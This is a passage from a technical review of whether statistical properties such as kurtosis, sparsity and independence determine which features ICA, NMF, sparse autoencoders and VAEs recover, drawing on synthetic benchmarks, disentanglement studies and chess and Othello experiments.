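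Kurtosis also explains why, in the original experiment, the algorithms succeeded on one version with overlapping boxes and failed on the other, even though both had the same boxes, sparsity and independence. The stated distributions give excess kurtoses of about 0.8 and 0.6 for the version that worked, compared with 0.26 and 0.09 for the version that didn't.

The algorithms may have succeeded with small boxes by separating the background noise, so this success is weaker evidence for sparsity than it looks. The noise is logistic, with an excess kurtosis of 1.2, and would be long-tailed enough for both algorithms on its own. Adding a small box lowers the excess kurtosis to 0.88. Overlapping the boxes also creates little dependence. Even when 95% of the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the correlation between the two components is only about 0.09, because unrelated background noise supplies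 most of the variance.

Calhoun and colleagues' results with very large boxes seem less convincing as evidence against the sparsity claim. They treat these results as direct evidence because nearly every pixel is active and the algorithms perform best there. But by the same calculation, kurtosis peaks when the box covers about 95% of the image. Such a component is close to one value on most pixels and differs from it on the remaining 5%, so it is sparse once its mean is subtracted. Calhoun and colleagues themselves point out that any measure of sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

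The two papers also disagree about a scatter plot with two crossing streaks, a common illustration of ICA. For each point, one coordinate, chosen at random, comes from a wide Gaussian and the other from a Gaussian ten times narrower. Daubechies and colleagues described the components as Gaussian and argued that only sparsity could explain why ICA separated them. The reply by Calhoun and colleagues is clearly right on this point, because a variable drawn sometimes from a wide Gaussian and sometimes from a narrow one isn't Gaussian. If the two are equally likely, its excess kurtosis is about 2.9, and Calhoun and colleagues measured 3.1 and 3.5 in their version.

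The kurtosis of the sources can't explain why the algorithms succeeded on the boxes with no overlap and narrow spread, because those boxes have the same individual distributions as the overlapping boxes on which both algorithms failed. Calhoun and colleagues did not test this case, because they generated only independent sources, but they note that the field already knew ICA could separate some dependent sources. A likely explanation is that when no pixel is active in both components, the active pixels lie along the two source axes, like the radial streaks in Thurstone's plots, and a search for long tails finds those axes. The algorithm that learned the distributions did less well on these boxes, which suggests that the true components were not the most independent pair available.

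The scanner experiment has a confound similar to the one with the boxes. A noiseless wedge that activates a third of the voxels has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, but InfoMax's usual setting is meant for sources with positive excess kurtosis. In a region ten times larger, the same wedge activates one voxel in thirty and has an excess kurtosis of 25. Enlarging the region therefore makes the source both sparser and better suited to the algorithm's usual setting, so we can't tell from this experiment which change helped.

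The simulations don't fully support either title. ICA does not need sparse sources if the algorithm can adapt to their distribution. But InfoMax and FastICA, in the settings common in brain imaging, search for sources with long-tailed distributions, and they can find long-tailed or well-separated components that are not independent. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* (2026) still describes ICA of brain scans as maximising independence. This is the method's stated aim, but it doesn't settle which property of the maps makes the default algorithms work.

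### When images determine their parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) constrains signs instead of assuming independence or sparsity. It approximates a table of images $X$ by a product $WH$, where $W$ and $H$ have no negative entries. Each image is then a sum of parts that can add brightness but never cancel each other. In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) asked when these parts are the ones that generated the images.

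Their answer is geometric. The non-negative weighted sums of a set of parts form a cone. This cone must contain every image and stay inside the region where no pixel is negative, which for two pixels is a quarter of the plane. Suppose neither pixel is ever more than twice as bright as the other. The parts (1, 0) and (0, 1) can then rebuild all the images, but so can (2, 1) and (1, 2), as well as many pairs in between. If instead some images have only the first pixel lit and others only the second, the cone has to reach both edges of the region, so only (1, 0) and (0, 1) remain.

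Donoho and Stodden prove that the cone is unique when enough of the data lie on the edges of the allowed region in this way. They then describe image collections that meet this requirement. In these collections, each part has *separated support*, roughly some pixels that no other part uses, and the parts occur in every possible combination, which is called *factorial sampling*. If a figure never raised its left arm without its right, NMF could return both arms as one part.

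Donoho and Stodden's Swimmer images show a stick figure with a torso and four limbs. Each limb takes one of four positions, and the collection contains all $4^4 = 256$ combinations. Donoho and Stodden ran published NMF code on one of their artificial collections and report that it performed as the theory predicted.

The limb positions would be poor targets for the methods discussed so far. Each appears in a quarter of the images, which gives it an excess kurtosis of about −0.7. Two positions of the same limb never occur together, so they are not independent. NMF can still identify them because it relies on the pixels being nonnegative and on the range of combinations of limb positions in the data.

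The torso is harder for NMF to isolate, even though a person would probably name it first. Every image contains the torso and exactly one of the four left-arm positions, so attaching the torso to all four left-arm parts rebuilds every image perfectly. Attaching half of it to each left-arm part and the other half to each right-leg part works equally well. A part that never changes violates the conditions, and being meaningful to people doesn't make it easier for NMF to isolate.

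### Recovering 3,200 random features

A realistic test of SAEs needs many more sources than dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 features:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i.$$

Each $f_i$ is a random vector of length one, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is a positive strength, usually close to 1. Features are active independently, with about 20 active in each example. In one version, every feature is active on 0.625% of examples. In the other, the frequencies have a long tail, from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

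Korznikov and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE on these data. The SAEs differ mainly in how they limit activity. To match the data, the researchers gave each SAE a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active entries per example. They measured recovery by the cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest dictionary entry.

| Design | Treatment of the code | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
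|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the 20 largest entries for each example | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest entries across a batch, 20 per example on average | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | learns a threshold for each entry | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | makes smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one rebuild the data too | almost none | 7–9% |

With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With long-tailed frequencies, all four explained about 71%. Someone who saw only these figures could not tell that most of the true features were missing.

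The data suit the statistical explanation very well. The sources are independent, and in the version with equal frequencies, the on/off part of each source has an excess kurtosis of about 155. TopK recovered nearly all of the sources even though their directions are random and correspond to no concept, which is good evidence that it selects directions by their statistics.

But the other three designs failed on the same data. Since TopK succeeded, the activations must contain enough information to identify the features. The failures therefore come from the designs or the way they train, and sparse data are not sufficient for recovery. Even BatchTopK failed, though it differs from TopK mainly in limiting the total number of active entries across examples rather than the number in each one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves the optimiser less room to find alternative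 codes. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Each example in these data has 20 active entries, more than the coherence guarantee described earlier covers. In 100 dimensions, 3,200 directions must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.098, which limits the guarantee to codes with at most five active entries. By a rough calculation, interference between features makes about 50 inactive features score as high on a given example as a typical active one. TopK may therefore have learned the right directions and still activate some wrong entries.

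In the long-tailed version, the designs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. A feature's contribution to the variance is roughly proportional to its frequency, so giving a rare feature an entry improves an SAE's reconstruction only a little. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. A sparsity constraint limits how many entries are active at once, but the reconstruction error largely determines which features get an entry. Kurtosis-based ICA, in contrast, favors rare features.

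TopK's advantage may not carry over to real models. Korznikov and colleagues fixed TopK's dictionary or encoder at random values and found that, on activations from a language model, these versions remained competitive with the fully trained one. They conclude that TopK's superior recovery is an artefact of the simplified simulation.

### Features that depend on each other

Real concepts are unlikely to be independent. For example, a text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds such dependencies into a larger simulation, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and feature frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of each parent can be active at once. Additional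 correlations make some features more likely to occur together.

The SAEs in this benchmark have only 4,096 entries. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately made the dictionary too small to recover every feature, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE has entries. Each entry could still match one feature cleanly.

None of the five designs they tested came close to doing this for every entry. They treated each entry as a detector for its closest true feature and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.97. The two averages cover somewhat different features, but they suggest that a linear method trained with the true labels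 could recover much of the information the SAEs missed.

An SAE could even reconstruct activations well while learning worse features. A *matching pursuit* SAE picks its entries one at a time, subtracting each entry's contribution before picking the next. It explained more variance than any other design, but its entries matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the features' directions overlapped more, this SAE explained even more variance but matched the features less well. It apparently used the accidental overlaps to reconstruct activations from the wrong entries.

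Stronger correlations between features also raised the explained variance and slightly lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso connect this to earlier findings that SAEs merge features that often occur together, as in the "French legal texts" example.

The two groups agree that sparse, linear features do not guarantee recovery, but disagree about which design recovers the most. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench and measured the average cosine between true and learned features. With 20 active entries per example, TopK scored 0.64, JumpReLU 0.44, BatchTopK 0.32 and Matryoshka 0.31. With 100 active entries, TopK rose to 0.83 and Matryoshka was still last, at 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not test plain TopK, found that Matryoshka matched features best of the designs they tested.

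Differences in measurement could account for some of this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each entry with a different feature before averaging, while a plain average of best cosines lets one entry match several features. Korznikov and colleagues also kept the training settings from their own simulation. On this benchmark, they found that designs that explained more variance generally recovered features better, the opposite of what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for Matryoshka and matching pursuit.

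TopK's lead on this benchmark also makes it less clear that its success was an artefact. The features here are correlated and hierarchical, so independence can't be the only reason TopK does well. Another simplification might still be responsible, such as the assumption that every feature is a single fixed direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real language model has or how strongly they depend on one another, so they had to choose these settings without knowing the true values.

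## Data sets whose meaningful factors are labelled

Random sources can show whether a method recovers what generated the data. Rendered images can also show whether it finds things people have names for. A program draws each image from settings such as an object's shape, size, colour and position. People describing the image would name these settings, or *factors*, and the researcher knows their values for every image. Board games provide similar labels, because the moves so far determine which piece stands on which square.

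The image collections dSprites and Shapes3D are especially common in this work. dSprites shows a white shape on a black background and varies its outline, size, rotation and position. Shapes3D shows an object in a room and varies its shape and size, three colours and the viewing angle. Both contain every combination of values once, so the factors are independent. But none of the factors is sparse, because all the values of a factor are equally common. These collections can therefore test whether a method finds named factors that are independent and non-Gaussian, but not whether it finds sparse ones.

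### Disentanglement and variational autoencoders

In a *disentangled* representation, a change in one factor changes only one coordinate. Researchers hope to learn such a representation without labels because, according to *Representation Learning* (2012), the factors behind real data tend to change independently of each other, and only a few change at a time from one input to the next.

Most attempts use a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder turns an image $x$ into a mean $\mu_j$ and a noise level $\sigma_j$ for each of a few coordinates. The decoder receives the means with random noise of that size added, and produces an approximate image $\hat x$. The version known as β-VAE minimises the average of

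$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right).$$

The second term is zero when every coordinate is pure Gaussian noise and carries no information about the image. A larger $\beta$ therefore pushes the network to encode less information about the image. Other versions add a penalty for dependence between coordinates.

A common score for the result is the *mutual information gap* (MIG). For each factor, one measures how much information each coordinate carries about it, subtracts the second-highest amount from the highest, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The MIG is the average of these values over all factors. It is 1 if each factor has one coordinate that determines it and no other coordinate carries information about it, and 0 if, for every factor, the two most informative coordinates carry equal amounts.

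### Why independence is not enough for rendered images

Moving a white square across a black background doesn't add a fixed pattern of pixels to the image, so a renderer does not mix factors linearly, and Comon's theorem does not apply. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that factors that are mixed nonlinearly cannot be recovered without further assumptions, even if they are independent and non-Gaussian.

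The proof constructs a second set of factors that fits the data equally well. It first replaces each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and then replaces the percentile by the value a standard Gaussian variable has at that percentile. The factors are now independent Gaussians, so rotating them keeps them independent. The proof applies a rotation that mixes all of them and then undoes the first two steps.

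Suppose two independent factors are uniform between 0 and 1, with values 0.9 and 0.5. The corresponding Gaussian values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.82. If the first factor drops to 0.5 while the second stays the same, both new values drop to 0.5. The new factors therefore mix the old ones, but they are also independent and uniform. A second renderer could convert them back to the old factors and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies, so no method could determine from the images alone, however many there are, which set of factors to return.

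Linear ICA avoids this problem because the conversion to Gaussian values and back is not linear. Locatello and colleagues note that Hyvärinen and Pajunen reported similar results for nonlinear ICA in 1999. The later paper adds an explicit construction in which every new factor depends on every old one.

The proof requires factors with a continuous distribution, so it doesn't directly cover on/off concepts. But two fair coin flips have a similar ambiguity. Whether the first coin lands heads and whether the two coins match are also independent and equally likely to be true or false, and together they determine both flips.

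The theorem limits the statistical explanation but does not refute it. If the factors can be mixed in any way, their distributions are not enough to identify the ones people name. Identifying them also requires an assumption about how factors affect the data. Locatello and colleagues make the same point when they say that real data may have a structure that suitable methods could use.

### Twelve thousand models

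Locatello and colleagues also tested how well existing methods work in practice. They trained six kinds of VAE on seven data sets, with six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All used the same network architecture.

On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Penalty strength explained a further 22%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Models with a good seed and a poor penalty setting often scored higher than models with a poor seed and a good setting.

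The good runs were also hard to identify without labels. Reconstruction error and the other quantities computed in training a VAE showed no clear relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen for their score on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when tested with a new seed on the same data set and measure. On a randomly drawn data set and measure, this fell to 54.9%. The choice of measure also matters. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, points out that the measures do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

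Researchers can therefore select features for their meaning themselves, as they can when they tune a sparsity penalty. If someone trains 50 models and publishes the one whose coordinates best match shape and colour, they have chosen those features for their meaning, regardless of which features the training objective favours.

### An assumption that restores recovery

In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) proposed the assumption of *local isometry*. A renderer satisfies it if a small step in the factors, in any direction and from any starting point, changes the image by a distance equal to the length of the step. Equivalently, $J^\top J=I$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the factors.

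Local isometry, meaning that equal small steps in the factors produce equal changes in the image, rules out the alternative factors in the impossibility proof. Those factors come from converting uniform values to Gaussian ones, rotating them and converting them back, which stretches some regions and squeezes others. Equal steps in the alternative factors therefore produce unequal changes in the image. The only smooth changes of coordinates that preserve all small distances are rotations, reflections and shifts. This leaves the familiar problem of choosing a rotation, which ICA can solve if the factors are non-Gaussian.

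The algorithm has two stages, one for each assumption. The first stage uses an older method called Hessian eigenmaps, which finds the nearest neighbours of each image, runs PCA within each neighbourhood, and fits the local results together into one map. With unlimited data, this map matches the true factors up to a linear transformation. The second stage uses FastICA to separate the factors. Horan and colleagues show that the factors need not satisfy local isometry, as long as some rescaled and linearly mixed version of them does.

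They tested the algorithm on images from StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic images. For each of eight collections, they chose two of the network's internal directions, such as those controlling a cat's pose and fur colour, and generated 3,000 images. On one collection of cats, the average correlation between the recovered coordinates and the true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for an ordinary autoencoder. The algorithm succeeded on all eight collections, while the autoencoders did no better than PCA.

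These results support the statistical explanation, but they come from a favourable setting. People had already selected the directions for their meaning, in an earlier project that used PCA to find interpretable controls. Horan and colleagues also sampled the factors uniformly, which made them non-Gaussian. If they had drawn the same poses and colours from Gaussian distributions, the cats would have been just as recognisable, but FastICA could not have identified the correct rotation.

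The sampling was also dense, with 3,000 images for two factors, or about 55 values per factor. Sampling six factors at the same density would require 27 billion images.

### The statistic behind a VAE's success

VAEs often disentangle dSprites and Shapes3D reasonably well, even though their objective treats the coordinates as standard Gaussians, which by itself favours no rotation. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, traced the preferred rotation to the noise that the encoder adds to each coordinate separately.

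A simplified calculation shows how this works. Near a given image, let $m_j$ be the change in the decoded image per unit of coordinate $j$. Noise of size $\sigma_j$ then adds $\sigma_j^2\lVert m_j\rVert^2$ to the reconstruction error, while the second part of the objective contributes $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\log\sigma_j^2$, if the noise is small. With the best noise level for each coordinate, the total is

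$$\text{constant}+\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j\log\lVert m_j\rVert^2.$$

This sum is smallest for the rotation that makes the vectors $m_j$ perpendicular. Suppose one factor changes the image by 3 units and another changes it by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction. If each factor has its own coordinate, the vectors have lengths 3 and 1, and the product is 3. If the coordinates are at 45 degrees to the factors, both vectors have length √5 and the product is 5, which raises the objective by about $0.51\beta$. If the two factors changed the image equally, every rotation would give the same sum.

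A VAE aligns its coordinates with the principal components of small neighbourhoods in the data, a calculation that doesn't involve kurtosis or sparsity. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) claims that recovery is guaranteed if the factors have perpendicular effects of this kind, are independent, and include at most one Gaussian. The preprint presents this as a direct challenge to the impossibility result, but the two are compatible because the impossibility result concerns arbitrary renderers and the guarantee covers only a restricted class of them.

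### Changing the images and keeping the labels

If this explanation is right, it should be possible to prevent disentanglement without changing the factors. Zietlow and colleagues did so by adding a faint pattern to each image. They trained several β-VAEs on the original images and kept the ones with the best and worst MIG scores. They then trained another network to draw patterns that made the images easier to reconstruct from the worst model's coordinates and harder to reconstruct from the best model's. This network had to compress each image's factors into a single number and draw the pattern from that number.

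The pattern changed each pixel by at most 10% of the range from black to white on dSprites and 17.5% on Shapes3D. Every object kept its shape, size, colour and position, and the factors kept the same distributions and stayed independent. As a control, Zietlow and colleagues added random noise of the same maximum size. They then trained new models with ten seeds per setting. The table gives the average MIG scores.

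| Method | Shapes3D, original | Shapes3D, pattern | Shapes3D, noise | dSprites, original | dSprites, pattern | dSprites, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| TC-β-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

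On Shapes3D, the pattern cut the scores of all four VAEs by more than half, while noise did not lower them. The β-VAE's score fell almost to that of an ordinary autoencoder (0.06), whose training does nothing to align its coordinates with the factors. The dSprites results are less clear, because noise alone lowered most of the scores, and it lowered FactorVAE's more than the pattern did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hides factors that have little effect on the image, such as rotation.

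The size of the effect also depends on the measure. A different score, based on how useful each coordinate is for predicting each factor, fell from 0.73 to 0.43 for the β-VAE on Shapes3D. Noise alone lowered it to 0.56. Retuning the penalty partly restored the score, but only once the models had begun to drop necessary coordinates.

The pattern did not reduce the scores of PCL, a form of nonlinear ICA that learns from how factors change over time, so the factors could still be recovered. SlowVAE also uses time, on the assumption that changes between successive images are sparse. That assumption held equally well for the altered images, yet SlowVAE's score on Shapes3D fell from 0.53 to 0.13. Zietlow and colleagues conclude that SlowVAE had relied more on local variance than on sparsity in time.

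This is strong evidence that statistics determine which features VAEs find. The labels and the recognisable content of the pictures had not changed, so a method that found shape or colour because of its meaning should have kept finding it. But the statistic here is local variance, and the experiment didn't alter the sparsity or kurtosis of the factors. It therefore supports the general claim that statistics determine which features a method returns, but not the more specific claim about sparse and non-Gaussian directions.

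It also does not explain why named factors and local variance agree in the original images. One likely reason is that people made these data sets using a renderer with a few controls, each with its own visible effect. Zietlow and colleagues say it is unknown whether real-world data have the same structure.

Several of the entangled models combined wall colour and viewing angle in the same way, with colour as the angle around a circle and viewing angle as the distance from its centre. Although this counts as a failure, it is a sensible code because hues form a circle.

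A simpler experiment gave a similar result without optimising images against a particular method. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) introduced XYSquares, a data set of images in which squares move between the points of a grid. When the points are 8 pixels apart, a square's positions don't overlap, so moving it one step changes as many pixels as moving it across the image. VAEs failed to disentangle the positions, although the positions are easy to name. Their disentanglement scores improved as the spacing fell towards 1 pixel and neighbouring positions began to overlap.

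### Factors that occur together

The factors in all these data sets are independent, which is rarely true of the things people name. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes 4,260 models trained on images with correlated factors. Existing methods mixed the correlated factors together in their coordinates because they require the coordinates to be independent, as with deposits and withdrawals in ICA. A few labels were enough to correct the coordinates afterwards.

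*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that correlated factors cannot be encoded in independent parts of a representation, even when every factor is labelled. The problem therefore lies in the statistical target, and labels don't help if the method still requires independence.

A method that doesn't reward independence can do better. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) trains a model so that recombining parts of different images gives valid images. When one, two or three pairs of factors in Shapes3D were correlated, one disentanglement score stayed between 0.93 and 1.00, compared with 0.98 without correlations. Another fell from 0.84 to about 0.80. The correlations were mild, so these results don't show how well the method would work when factors nearly always occur together.

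### Chess and Othello

Board games have many correlated factors and make it possible to test SAEs on a trained language model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small networks that predict the next move in a game, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The networks received only lists of moves, but earlier work had found that linear classifiers, or *probes*, could recover the positions of the pieces from their activations.

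Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 SAEs for each game on 512-dimensional activations, with 4,096 or 8,192 dictionary entries. They compared the features with a list of board properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". *Coverage* is the F1 score of the feature that best detects each property, averaged over properties. *Reconstruction* measures how well one can rebuild the board using only features that detect a property with at least 95% precision. The table shows the best scores for the contents of the squares, both for these SAEs and for SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

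| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The random network received the same moves, which completely determine the board, so the statistics of the input were not sufficient, and the network had to learn to represent the board first. Even a probe trained with labels scored only 0.26 on the random chess network, so there was little for any linear method to find. The SAE's failure on that network is therefore not evidence that SAEs favour concepts.

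Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features detect a combination of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Each of these features gives reliable information about two squares but misses most positions with only one of the pieces. This resembles the "French legal texts" entry described earlier. The SAE recovers the information people care about but divides it up differently from how people do.

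The properties are also rarer in chess than in Othello. A chessboard holds at most 32 pieces, and there are 768 combinations of piece and square, so the average property is present in at most 4% of positions. An Othello board fills up from 4 discs to as many as 64, and there are 128 combinations of disc colour and square, so the average property is present in roughly a quarter of positions. A property present in 4% of positions has an excess kurtosis of about 20, while one present in a quarter has an excess kurtosis of about −0.7. SAEs nevertheless reconstructed Othello boards at least as well as chessboards.

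This doesn't necessarily count against the sparsity explanation, because many rare features can together cover a common property. For example, if each feature detects one arrangement of discs that includes a given square, every feature can be sparse even though the property is common. The low coverage in Othello fits this account. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how often each property occurs, so we can't tell from their results whether individual features match rare properties better than common ones.

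Their scores for chess strategy show how much frequency and notation can affect such comparisons.

| Property of the position | Linear probe | Best SAE feature | Best SAE feature, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* capture is available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
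| Player could give check next move | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

*En passant* is a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after certain moves by the opponent, so it is rare. The large gap between the trained and the random network makes it the most convincing case of a single feature matching a named concept. The perfect score for check is less impressive because chess notation marks a check with a plus sign.

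Having a queen is common, but a feature of the random network detects it almost as well as one from the trained network. Karvonen and colleagues explain that such properties correlate with the move number, since players tend to lose their queens as the game goes on. Uninformative features can also score highly on common properties. If a property is present in a fraction $p$ of positions, a feature that is always active has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.52 when $p$ is 35%. This could explain both networks' scores on whether a player can give check.

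Move number can also mislead in the main comparison. Probes find very little about the board in the first layer of the chess network, yet an SAE on that layer reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 when the score included pieces still on their starting squares. It scored 0.01 without them. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left those pieces out.

Many of the SAE features responded to particular characters in the list of moves and had nothing to do with the board. Others fitted a property that was not on the list of labels. One feature was active for a knight on e2 or on e7. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opponent's knight one square in front of the opponent's back row, which is e7 when White is to move and e2 when Black is. This agrees with earlier results from probes, which could decode the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" but not "white" and "black". Labels defined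 by colour would therefore have missed concepts that the networks represented.

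## Experiments that keep the data and change the method

Zietlow and colleagues kept the labels and changed the images. The opposite experiment is to run different methods on the same data. Methods with different designs should find similar features if the data's statistics determine the features, and different ones if the method's design does.

Methods that all reward sparse scores may find the same features because they share that reward. If two runs of one method find different features when only their random starting points differ, the method's design can't be the reason. Either the data and the objective allow many solutions, or training didn't reach the best one.

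### Five algorithms and three senses

In *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) ran five algorithms on images, sounds and records of touch: ICA, sparse coding, a sparse autoencoder, K-means and a restricted Boltzmann machine. K-means sorts examples into clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a filter. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network whose hidden units learn to generate data like the training examples.

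The images were Olshausen and Field's outdoor photographs, and the sounds were a mixture of speech and natural recordings. For touch, volunteers in blue latex gloves grasped objects dusted with white powder, and photographs of the gloves showed where the powder had rubbed off in each of 1,248 grasps. The researchers whitened the images and sounds before running the algorithms.

All five algorithms learned localised filters from the photographs over a broad range of settings. On the touch data, their finger filters stayed within a single finger and their palm filters were larger, whereas principal components typically spanned several fingers. Saxe and colleagues then altered the data to imitate experiments on animals. They removed all but one orientation from some of the images, added a pulsing tone to the sounds, and fused two fingers of the glove before collecting 782 more grasps. On the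 altered data, every algorithm learned too many filters for the remaining orientation and for the tone's frequency, as well as filters that covered both fused fingers.

The researchers chose algorithms that learn sparse representations and were already known to produce edge-like filters from images. Even K-means has a very sparse code, because it assigns each example to exactly one cluster. They also trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings that best matched recordings from animals' brains, so some of the agreement could come from fitting every algorithm to the same target. This is less of a worry because settings chosen for one sense did only slightly worse on the other two. Some neurons in monkeys respond to a single blob of light, but none of the five algorithms learned filters of that kind, and the fitting can't explain this shared failure.

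### Many models, one search

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why such different algorithms agree. A Hebbian rule strengthens a neuron's connection to an input when the input and the neuron's response are large together. In the nonlinear version, the change in the weights is

$$\Delta w \propto x\,f(w\cdot x),$$

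where $f$ combines the neuron's response curve with the rule for changing its connections. Sparse coding with a single unit has this form, with a threshold in the response curve. ICA has it too, with a linear response and a nonlinear learning rule. If $w$ has a fixed length, the rule climbs towards the direction with the largest average of $F(w\cdot x)$, where $f$ is the derivative of $F$.

Brito and Gerstner compared five such functions, taken from models of sparse coding, ICA and neurons in the cortex. On whitened patches of photographs, the average of each function was higher for localised, oriented filters than for random patterns or edges that crossed the whole patch. They then ran the learning rule with these five functions and five more. Seven of the ten produced localised, oriented filters, and flipping the sign of any of those seven produced random patterns.

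A standard approximation shows why the exact function matters so little. For whitened data with a symmetric distribution close to a Gaussian,

$$E[F(y)] \approx E[F(\nu)] + \frac{\kappa(y)}{24}\,E[F''''(\nu)],$$

where $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The last average is the same for every direction, so $F$ ranks directions by their kurtosis. Its size changes how fast the rule learns, and its sign decides whether the rule seeks the highest kurtosis or the lowest. For a response that is zero below a threshold $\theta$ and rises in a straight line above it, the average is positive exactly when $\theta$ is positive. Brito and Gerstner found the same condition by comparing a Laplace variable with a Gaussian one. Photographs are too far from Gaussian for the formula to be accurate, but the ranking held up in their simulations.

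The formula also accounts for the three exceptions. If $f$ is linear, the fourth derivative of $F$ is zero, and the rule does not favour any direction because whitening has made all variances equal. If $f$ is symmetric, the kurtosis term averages to zero, so only lopsidedness in the data can influence the learned filters. The two symmetric functions tested produced localised filters without orientation.

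This is good evidence that long-tailed image statistics are responsible for edge filters. A single neuron was enough, so an edge filter requires neither an overcomplete dictionary nor a population in which few neurons are active at once. The penalty in sparse coding corresponds to an assumption about how the code's values are distributed, but Brito and Gerstner point out that the learned features generally don't have that distribution. The five algorithms rank directions by nearly the same quantity, so their agreement shows that the details of the search are unimportant but doesn't count as five independent pieces of evidence. The objective of the search matters a great deal, as the sign flip shows.

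Preprocessing and the number of neurons can also matter more than the choice of $f$. When Brito and Gerstner used incompletely whitened images, prepared as in the original sparse coding work, a network of four neurons learned patterns that spread over most of the patch. Variance dominated the learning, much as it does in PCA. Localised filters appeared only in larger networks, where the neurons inhibit one another and so divide up the image between them.

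### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

The results for language models are much less tidy. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 dictionary entries and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random initial weights.

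The order of the entries is arbitrary, so the researchers matched the entries of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 entries on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

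These figures are lower than we would expect if an SAE listed the features a model really uses, but they are far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia's layer, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a cosine of about 0.15. So the data and the objective determine a good share of the dictionary.

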